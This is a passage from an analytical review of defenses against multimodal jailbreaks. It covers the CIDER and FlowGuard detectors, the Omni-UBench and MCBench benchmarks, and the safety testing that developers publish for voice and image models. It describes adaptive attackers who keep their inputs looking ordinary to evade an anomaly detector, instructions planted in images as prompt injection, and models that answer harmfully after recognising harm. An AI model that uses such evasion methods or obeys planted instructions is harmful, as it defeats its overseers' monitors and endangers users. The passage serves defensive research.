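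Similarity by itself was a poor guide, since it varied widely from one request to another. The team's solution was to clean the picture with denoising software and measure how much the similarity fell. CIDER raises an alarm if

sim(text, original picture) − sim(text, cleaned picture) > τ,

where sim compares the embeddings of the text and the picture, and τ is a threshold. Cleaning removes part of the computed noise, so the similarity drops. It changes much less for an ordinary photograph.

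CIDER detected about 80 percent of 800 pairs of a harmful request and an altered picture. It cut the attack success rate from 60 percent to zero on the open model LLaVA and from 57 to 9 percent on MiniGPT-4. It also reduced performance on ordinary tasks by roughly 30 percent, which would be unacceptable in most products.

That loss is surprising because the team set the threshold to let 95 percent of unaltered pictures through. But they chose it using harmful requests paired with unrelated photographs. An ordinary question is usually about its picture, so cleaning may blur the details that made the picture similar to the question. Xu and colleagues themselves attribute the loss to CIDER's outright refusal of any input it flags.

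Yeon and colleagues later tested CIDER again with different denoising software and got weaker results. Against the same type of altered picture, it lowered attack success on LLaVA from 51 to 11 percent. It also lowered attack success from 84 to 16 percent on pictures of written requests, which it was not designed for. But it reduced accuracy on ordinary questions about blurry and badly framed photographs taken by blind people from 56 to 35 percent.

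### FlowGuard

Yeon and colleagues introduced FlowGuard, a detector that examines the model's predictions rather than the picture. Before a model writes the first token of a reply, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. FlowGuard collects these probabilities three times: with only the user's text (P_text), with only the picture and a neutral request to describe it (P_image), and with both the user's text and the picture (P_both).

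The idea comes from partial information decomposition, a theory that divides what two sources reveal about something into what they share, what each reveals alone, and what only the combination reveals. Calculating these parts exactly isn't feasible for a large model, so the team uses four simpler measures.

| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the picture | KL(P_both ‖ P_text) | How far the prediction moves from the one based on text alone |
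| Influence of the text | KL(P_both ‖ P_image) | How far the prediction moves from the one based on the picture alone |
| Agreement | 1 − JSD(P_text ‖ P_image) | How much the two separate predictions overlap |
| Change in uncertainty | ½[H(P_text) + H(P_image)] − H(P_both) | Whether combining the inputs makes the prediction more certain |

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the discussion of speech and text. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL that ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions that don't overlap. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits.

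To illustrate the last measure, suppose that the text alone leaves four equally likely first tokens and the picture alone also leaves four. Each prediction then has an entropy of 2 bits. If the two inputs together leave two equally likely tokens, the entropy falls to 1 bit and the measure is 2 − 1 = 1. If they instead leave eight, the entropy rises to 3 bits and the measure is 2 − 3 = −1. Combining ordinary inputs usually makes the prediction more certain, while attacks often make it less certain.

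FlowGuard learns the normal range of the four measures from 10,000 ordinary questions about photographs, although 2,000 worked about as well. It never trains on attacks. An algorithm called an isolation forest splits the data at random and flags inputs that take only a few splits to separate from the rest.

Training FlowGuard without attacks seems to have helped it detect new ones. The team also trained a conventional classifier on the same four measures, using known attacks from one set. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random ordinary input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The conventional classifier scored 0.98 on the set it had trained on but only 0.61 and 0.56 on two others, while FlowGuard scored between 0.88 and 0.92 on all three. The 2016 classifier for garbled voice commands shared the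 conventional classifier's weakness on unfamiliar attacks.

#### How well it worked

The table shows average attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B for one of the three sets of harmful requests. Each average covers three attacks, except the figure for plain requests. Llama Guard 4 is a guardrail model from Meta.

| Input | No defense | CIDER | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 38% | 33% | 6% | 3% |
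| Attacks through text | 55% | 49% | 7% | 12% |
| Attacks through the picture | 64% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Attacks through both | 93% | 23% | 14% | 9% |

The paper reports that attack success rates fell from over 90 percent to under 15 percent, but those two figures describe different attacks. The success rate of attacks that had worked more than 90 percent of the time fell to about 9 percent. The highest remaining rate, 14.2 percent, was for a text attack that had started at 58.4 percent. FlowGuard did best against attacks that involved the picture, as one would expect from its design, and Llama Guard 4 was better against text attacks, so a developer could reasonably use both.

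FlowGuard raised a false alarm on 2.4 percent of ordinary inputs. It lowered accuracy on three sets of harmless questions by 2.3 to 2.6 percentage points, while CIDER lowered accuracy by about 21 points on the blind users' photographs alone. The three extra predictions took about 1.3 seconds in total.

A false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent is low for a research detector but could be a nuisance in a popular product. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and FlowGuard catches every attack, it will still raise about 24 false alarms for each real one. That may be tolerable if an alarm only triggers a second check, but closing someone's account because of one alarm would be much harder to justify.

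#### Agreement was the wrong thing to measure

The team also tested each of the four measures separately. On attacks that combine harmless-looking inputs, agreement had an AUC of about 0.32, which is worse than guessing, so ordinary inputs generally scored as more suspicious than attacks. Reversing the rule, so that close agreement counts as suspicious, would raise the AUC to 0.68, but that is still weak and might not hold for other attacks.

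The change in uncertainty did far better by itself, with an AUC above 0.88 on the attack sets. Removing it from the full detector lowered the AUC by 0.110 to 0.125 on two of those sets, more than removing any other measure did. The influence of the picture mattered most for the blind users' photographs, where removing it lowered the AUC by 0.150.

The paper describes FlowGuard as a monitor of consistency between modalities, but these results give "consistency" an unusual meaning, because an attack can pass a test for agreement between picture and text and still disturb the model's prediction when the model combines them. CIDER's altered pictures were an earlier sign of this, since they resembled the harmful requests more closely than ordinary photographs did.

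Comparing the combined prediction with the separate ones evidently gives FlowGuard a good deal more information than the model's uncertainty about its first token. A jailbreak may leave that token divided between the start of a refusal and the start of an answer, so detecting this uncertainty could have explained FlowGuard's results. But a detector based only on the entropy of the prediction let 58.7 percent of attacks succeed, compared with 8.3 percent for FlowGuard. The entropy detector also raised false alarms on 13.8 percent of ordinary inputs.

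### Attackers who know about the check

Fusion stopped careless attacks on vehicles much better than attacks designed with fusion in mind, so it is important to test FlowGuard against an attacker who knows how it works. Yeon and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the model and the detector, and the attacker tried to produce a harmful answer while keeping the four measures close to their ordinary average. The success rates below include attacks that set off the alarm, which happens when the anomaly score exceeds 0.5.

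| Effort to look ordinary | Attack success | Average anomaly score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Light | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Moderate | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Strong | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The more ordinary an attack looked, the less often it worked, but the researchers' conclusion that an attacker can have stealth or success but not both is too strong. In the last row, the average attack no longer sets off the alarm, the detector is barely better than guessing, and 6.8 percent of attacks still succeed. An attacker who made ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about half the time, though the study doesn't measure repeated attempts.

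The attacker in this test was also handicapped because he tried to stay close to the average of ordinary inputs, which is not quite what the detector measures. An input can lie far from the average and still look normal if enough ordinary inputs lie near it. The team used the average because the detector, an isolation forest, has no gradient for an attacker to follow. An attacker who searched by trial and error against the detector's actual score might do better.

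In a second test, the text and the picture both pushed the model toward the same agreeable opening words. Without a defense, 86.4 percent of 200 harmful requests succeeded, and FlowGuard cut this to 11.2 percent. The two inputs agreed on the most likely first token, but the probabilities of the other tokens still differed. The change in uncertainty averaged −0.31, compared with +0.42 for similar ordinary inputs. This is encouraging, but the attacker computed the text and the picture separately and coordinated only one word. A jailbreaker who controls both inputs could try to coordinate more of the prediction.

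An attacker might also try to postpone the harm until after the first token. Checking the first three tokens caught 2.1 percent of the attacks that a first-token check missed, but added about three times as much delay. The tests didn't include an attack designed to postpone the harm in this way.

Most of the evidence comes from open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. With FlowGuard, the average attack success was 7.9 percent on a 70-billion-parameter model to which the researchers had attached a vision encoder. On GPT-4.1-mini, where the detector could see only the 20 most likely tokens, the average was 10.4 percent, and one text attack still worked 15.5 percent of the time. These results suggest that the method doesn't depend on one design, but none of the models is close to today's strongest. There is no known outside replication yet.

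FlowGuard's baseline for normal inputs also comes from short questions about single photographs. The paper leaves long conversations and requests with several images to future work, and warns that the detector may flag rare but legitimate inputs. A screenshot of an error message or a page of a contract could easily count as unusual, so a developer would have to retrain the detector on what customers send.

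The tests also didn't cover prompt injection, where comparing channels should be most likely to work because the attacker controls only one of them. FlowGuard might detect that an instruction planted in a picture has an unusually strong influence on the reply. But a genuine road-closed sign should also strongly influence the reply, and the four measures can't distinguish it from a fake one.

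## What changes when one model accepts and produces every kind of signal?

FlowGuard, like many of the checks described so far, handles a picture with text. Omni-models accept any mixture of text, images, sound and video, and any-to-any models can also reply in several modalities, such as speech and images. Each extra input adds combinations that developers have to test, and each extra output can convey harmful content that a filter built for text would miss. In one large test, however, models detected harmful requests slightly more often when they arrived as text, video and sound together than as text alone.

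### How many combinations are there to test?

With n input modalities, a user can send any selection except an empty one, so the number of combinations is

2ⁿ − 1.

There are 15 possible combinations of text, images, sound and video: four single modalities, six pairs, four groups of three, and all four together. A fifth modality would raise the number to 31.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster when we also count outputs, input order and conversation turns. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a model that accepts any combination of text, audio, images and video and replies with any combination of text, audio and images. That gives 15 input combinations and 7 output combinations, or 105 pairings. If the order of the inputs matters and each appears at most once, the 15 input combinations become 64. A conversation with three user turns, each using any of the 15,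 can take 15³ = 3,375 forms.

The figure of 15 is a lower limit on the work of testing every combination. Google tested ShieldGemma 2, a guardrail model for images, on about 500 examples for each kind of harm, according to its *ShieldGemma model card*. At that rate, covering three kinds of harm in all 15 combinations would take 22,500 examples, and would still leave out the order of inputs, multi-turn conversations and the model's outputs.

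Even large benchmarks leave out some combinations of input types. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) converts 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, but these cover only nine of the 15 possible combinations. One missing combination is video with sound and no typed text, which people send when they point a phone at something and ask about it aloud. OpenAI's outside testers did try video and audio prompts in the last stage of testing GPT-4o.

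The number of signal combinations a model handles doesn't measure its risk, because a jailbreaker needs only one combination that works. A model that defends 14 combinations well and one poorly may be easier to attack than a model that accepts only text. Other combinations may add almost no risk if the model's refusals carry over to them, although its jailbreaks may carry over too.

### Detecting harm in mixed inputs

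*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general omni-models and eight guardrail models on 183,977 samples from 37 existing collections. The models only had to judge whether each request was safe, not answer it. The table gives the average share of unsafe inputs they detected.

| Input | Detected |
|---|---|
| Text | 86% |
| Sound | 90% |
| Image | 89% |
| Video | 42% |
| Text and sound | 87% |
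| Text and image | 83% |
| Text and video | 76% |
| Text, image and sound | 89% |
| Text, video and sound | 93% |

Detection didn't fall steadily as the number of modalities grew. It was by far the weakest for video alone, and the 42 percent average overstates how well most of the models did. Two of the 13 models that accepted video, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and MultiGuard, detected at least 98 percent of the harmful videos, but they also flagged most blank pictures and silent recordings as dangerous. Without those two, the average for video alone is about 31 percent.

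The models scored 93 percent on inputs combining text, video and sound, but they could have gotten most of these right without understanding the video. The inputs came from Omni-SafetyBench, which repeats the harmful content in the picture and the speech, and the models detected 90 percent of harmful requests in sound alone.

The models may also struggle specifically with written requests in videos, rather than with harmful videos in general. In the video-only samples, the harmful request appears as on-screen text, which the models detected well in still images. On a different collection, which mixes safe and unsafe videos, they averaged an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and both missed harm and false alarms lower the score. The larger version of the guardrail OmniGuard was trained on video but detected only 26 percent of the video-only samples, so training on harmful videos evidently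 doesn't guarantee that a guardrail will notice a written request in one.

### Harmless parts and blank inputs

The models did much worse on 150 pairs in which the text and picture each look harmless alone but are harmful together. On average, they detected 39 percent of these pairs.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether what the models flagged depended on content, by replacing harmful inputs with blank pictures, blank videos, silent recordings and repeated placeholder words. The models still flagged an average of 26 percent of the blank pictures, 23 percent of the silent recordings, 17 percent of the placeholder texts and 8 percent of the blank videos. In another test, the team paired ordinary pictures with harmless instructions worded like those in known jailbreaks.

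| Model | Harmless-looking pairs detected | False alarms on blank pictures | False alarms on jailbreak-like wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 0% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 69% | 99% | 79% |
| OmniGuard-7B (guardrail) | 8% | 0% | 3% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B (guardrail) | 73% | 0% | 74% |
| MultiGuard (guardrail) | 51% | 79% | 84% |
| Average of all models | 39% | 26% | 46% |

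Qwen2.5-Omni-3B would look like a good guardrail if judged only by the harm it detected. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B ignored the blank pictures, but it flagged harmless requests with suspicious wording about as often as it flagged the harmful pairs. MultiGuard's poor results call for some caution because Wang and colleagues rebuilt it on a different base model.

OmniGuard has the opposite problem. In *Omni-UBench*, it rarely raised false alarms but missed 92 percent of the harmless-looking pairs. The OmniGuard paper itself uses such a pair, a wish to fly with a picture of someone on a rooftop, to explain why guardrails have to consider inputs together. OmniGuard still had the best overall score of the dedicated guardrails, though two general models, MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored higher. Its developers trained it on more than 210,000 samples, each with a larger model's explanation of why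 the content was safe or unsafe. *OmniGuard* reports that the larger version of the guardrail did best in all four modalities in the developers' own tests.

OmniGuard detected only 44 percent of harmful inputs that combined text and a picture, but 90 percent of those that also included sound. A lack of training on mixed inputs can't fully explain the lower rate, because OmniGuard's training data included text paired with pictures.

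Further training can also make false alarms worse. When Wang and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o 4.5 as a guardrail, its score for detecting jailbreaks rose from 33.3 to 80.8 out of 100, but it also went from flagging almost none of the silent recordings to flagging 96 percent of them.

*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder for a model to score well by flagging everything as unsafe. Each of its 1,196 scenarios combines a picture, a sound and a written utterance. The scenarios come in pairs, in which changing one or two details turns an unsafe situation into a safe one, so a model that flags everything gets half of them right. The two best models got about 64.5 percent right.

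Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 73 percent of unsafe scenarios involving crime but wrongly flagged two-thirds of the safe ones. It also missed 56 percent of scenarios involving social harm, such as excluding people because of their identity. Luong and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to models reacting to a single worrying detail and ignoring evidence that the situation was safe. Models did better when a written description replaced the picture, so part of the difficulty is extracting the relevant details from an image.

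The other was Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which had flagged nearly every blank picture in *Omni-UBench*. Here it made the opposite mistake, classifying 77 percent of the unsafe social-harm scenarios as safe. The two teams gave it different instructions, and what a small model flags may depend on the instructions as much as on the content.

### Recognizing harm and still helping

Pan and colleagues measured how models answer harmful requests. They also asked each model to describe the input and counted only the requests it had understood, so a model was not rated safe just because it misunderstood a request. The table gives the share of those requests that led to harmful answers.

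| Model | One modality | Text and one other | Text, sound, and a picture or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7% | 20% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 26% | 37% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11% | 21% | 24% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 18% | 47% | 60% |
| Average of all 11 models | 16% | 31% | 37% |

Harmful answers generally became more common with each added modality, although the increase was small for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refusals followed a different pattern, but on seven of the 11 models, both refusals and harmful answers became more common between two modalities and three. Replies that were neither refusals nor harmful became rarer.

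The paper also combines the two rates into a safety score,

(1 − H)(1 + R/2) / 1.5,

where H is the share of harmful answers and R the share of refusals. The rates are a better guide than the published scores. For Gemini 3 Pro with three modalities, H is 0.275 and R is 0.635, which gives a score of about 0.64, but the paper prints 0.75. Averaging over the different forms of input shouldn't produce a gap that large.

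These results seem to conflict with *Omni-UBench*, where detection was no worse with three modalities, but the difference is probably in the task. When Gemini 2.5 Flash only judged inputs that combined text, video and sound, it flagged 96 percent of the harmful ones. When it answered inputs with three modalities, 37 percent of its answers were harmful. The two tests shared many samples, so the model evidently could detect most of this harm but often gave harmful answers anyway. In the earlier speech tests, Gemini 3 Flash likewise identified credentials as sensitive but disclosed them. One remedy is to have a model judge a request before answering it, which also worked well in the video tests.

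#### The weakest form

Since a jailbreaker can choose the form of a request, a model's weakest form matters more than its average. The weakest form varied by model. MiniCPM-o 2.6 did worst on text with a picture, giving harmful answers 73 percent of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on text with noisy speech, at 51 percent. For seven of the 11 models, the weakest form included speech with added noise, although only seven of the 24 forms tested included it. OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence in 2024 that background noise, echoes and interruptions made GPT-4o less safe, and these results give that some systematic support.

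#### Training on some combinations

The number of combinations would matter less if safety training on a few of them protected the rest. Pan and colleagues tested this on MiniCPM-o 2.6, using existing training datasets. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after training on two of them.

| Training | Text | Text and image | Text and speech | Text, image and speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
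| None added | 16% | 62% | 50% | 61% |
| Text | 6% | 40% | 27% | 40% |
| Text with images | 6% | 14% | 17% | 25% |

Training on text with images protected the model well against speech, which the training didn't contain. (The two sets also required different training methods, so modality may not explain the whole difference.) Converting the training data into the same modalities as the test protected it only slightly better. A developer may therefore not need separate training data for all 15 combinations, but this model still gave harmful answers to a quarter of requests that combined three modalities.

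None of these three benchmarks covers the strongest models of December 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Google's Gemini 4, so their percentages may overstate how often current models fail. The gap between recognizing harm and acting on it is worth retesting on the newer models, since better recognition alone wouldn't close it.

### Speech and pictures need their own checks

The benchmarks above evaluate models' written output. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which appears in all three, produces only text, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025). A model that generates speech or images can cause harm in ways that a text-only model can't.

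In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice in its reply. The transcript of such a reply could look normal. OpenAI trained the model to use a few approved voices and added a classifier that checks the output audio and stops it if the voice changes. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change, and about 4 percent of its alarms in English were false.

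Most of OpenAI's other checks on GPT-4o's speech used transcripts, which the company's existing text filter could process. Transcripts omit tone, sound effects and music, so OpenAI built separate filters to block music. It also restricted erotic and violent speech because hearing it may affect people more than reading it. A rule written for text may therefore be too lenient for speech, even when the filter gets every word right.

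Speech also leaves less time for safety checks. A chat service can finish checking a written answer before displaying it, but a voice assistant has to start talking almost immediately. GPT-4o took 0.32 seconds on average to respond to speech. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes newer voice models that can listen and talk at the same time. The system checks both sides of the conversation as it happens. It can redirect or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call, but the user may already have heard part of the reply.

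Pictures cause a different problem because they can contain writing that a text filter never receives. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how testers measured the image models' knowledge of biology and cybersecurity by having them write their reasoning and answers inside a picture, then grading the answers. The models stayed below OpenAI's thresholds for high capability, but the company applied the stricter biological safeguards anyway.

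The same card describes checks at several stages. A language model screens the request, and a second model examines the text and any uploaded pictures together, then checks the finished image. On prompts designed to produce forbidden images, the main model's system displayed an unsafe image 1.09 percent of the time.

That figure overstates how well the checks work, because 77 percent of the prompts led to a safe image. The system blocked 21.9 percent, which is about 95 percent of the cases that didn't end in a safe image. By the same calculation, it stopped more than 99 percent of sexual content but only about 78 percent of content involving violent or nonviolent wrongdoing.

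### When one model's output becomes another's input

GPT-Live can pass complex work to other OpenAI models during a conversation. OpenAI relies partly on those models' safety training to keep the results safe, and it tested GPT-Live with delegation switched on. This is the right setup to test because customers will use it, but the combined score doesn't show which model prevented the harm. A later change to either model could weaken the protection.

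A generated picture can also reach another model when someone uploads it for editing or posts it on a web page that another company's assistant reads. Any written instruction in the picture could then work as a prompt injection. The check on the first model may have screened only for violence or nudity and let the picture through.

A chain of models can be safer than a single model, because harmful content has to get past every check. But the benefit shrinks if the checks share a weakness, or if converting one kind of signal to another removes evidence of harm. A text filter that gets only a transcript can't detect a cloned voice, and a summary of a picture may leave out a harmful sentence written in it.

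OpenAI adds an invisible watermark and metadata about origin to generated pictures. These can help the next system recognize that a picture came from an AI model, but they don't reveal whether it contains a hostile instruction. An attacker can also use an ordinary photograph instead.

### What developers publish about each modality

For the GPT-4o card, OpenAI converted its written safety tests into speech and scored the model on both versions, a comparison missing from its later cards for voice and images. The model's answers were safe 95 percent of the time in text and 93 percent in speech, and it avoided unnecessary refusals about equally often in both. OpenAI also found no meaningful difference in safety between its own synthetic voices and a set based on 27 speakers from many countries.

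OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic speech may not represent the intonation, background noise or overlapping voices of ordinary calls, and gave no figures for how noise or interruptions affect safety.

By 2026 OpenAI had built tests specifically for voice. The table compares some of GPT-Live-1's scores with those of the older voice mode. The best score is 1.

| Kind of request | Real prompts, older model | Real prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, older model | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 |
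|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The gains are probably real, but their size is hard to interpret. OpenAI built the tests around requests that the older models had handled badly or were likely to handle badly, so a new model could score higher without being much safer overall. The decline on emotional reliance wasn't statistically significant.

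The test with real prompts is also less informative about sound than its name suggests, because OpenAI transcribed users' recordings before generating the model's responses. The model did receive the synthetic prompts as speech. Testers also tried altered audio. OpenAI says follow-up rounds confirmed that its fixes for the problems testers found were robust, but the card doesn't give success rates for these attacks or compare the same requests in text and speech.

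The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports results by type of harm, so the weaker performance on wrongdoing is visible. It doesn't report how many prompts the tests used or how often the system blocked harmless requests. It describes the accuracy of the biological safeguards only as comparable to that of OpenAI's text systems.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a more capable model and includes tests of harmful requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Resistance to instructions planted in third-party content rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. But an average can't show whether an instruction in a picture works more often than one in text, which a company would need to know before letting an agent read pictures from strangers.

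Developers now often publish separate cards for different modalities. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists cards for ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1 alongside those for its GPT-6 models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has separate entries for Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, the image model Nano Banana 2.1 and the Gemini 3.8 audio models.

Separate cards can cover harms specific to one modality, such as voice imitation. But at least in the OpenAI cards for voice and images, the tests use different requests and different scores, so readers can't tell from GPT-Live's 0.97 on illicit behavior and the image system's 1.09 percent of unsafe pictures which product is easier to misuse. Scoring a shared set of requests in every modality a product accepts would make that comparison possible, and OpenAI already had such a set for text and speech in 2024.
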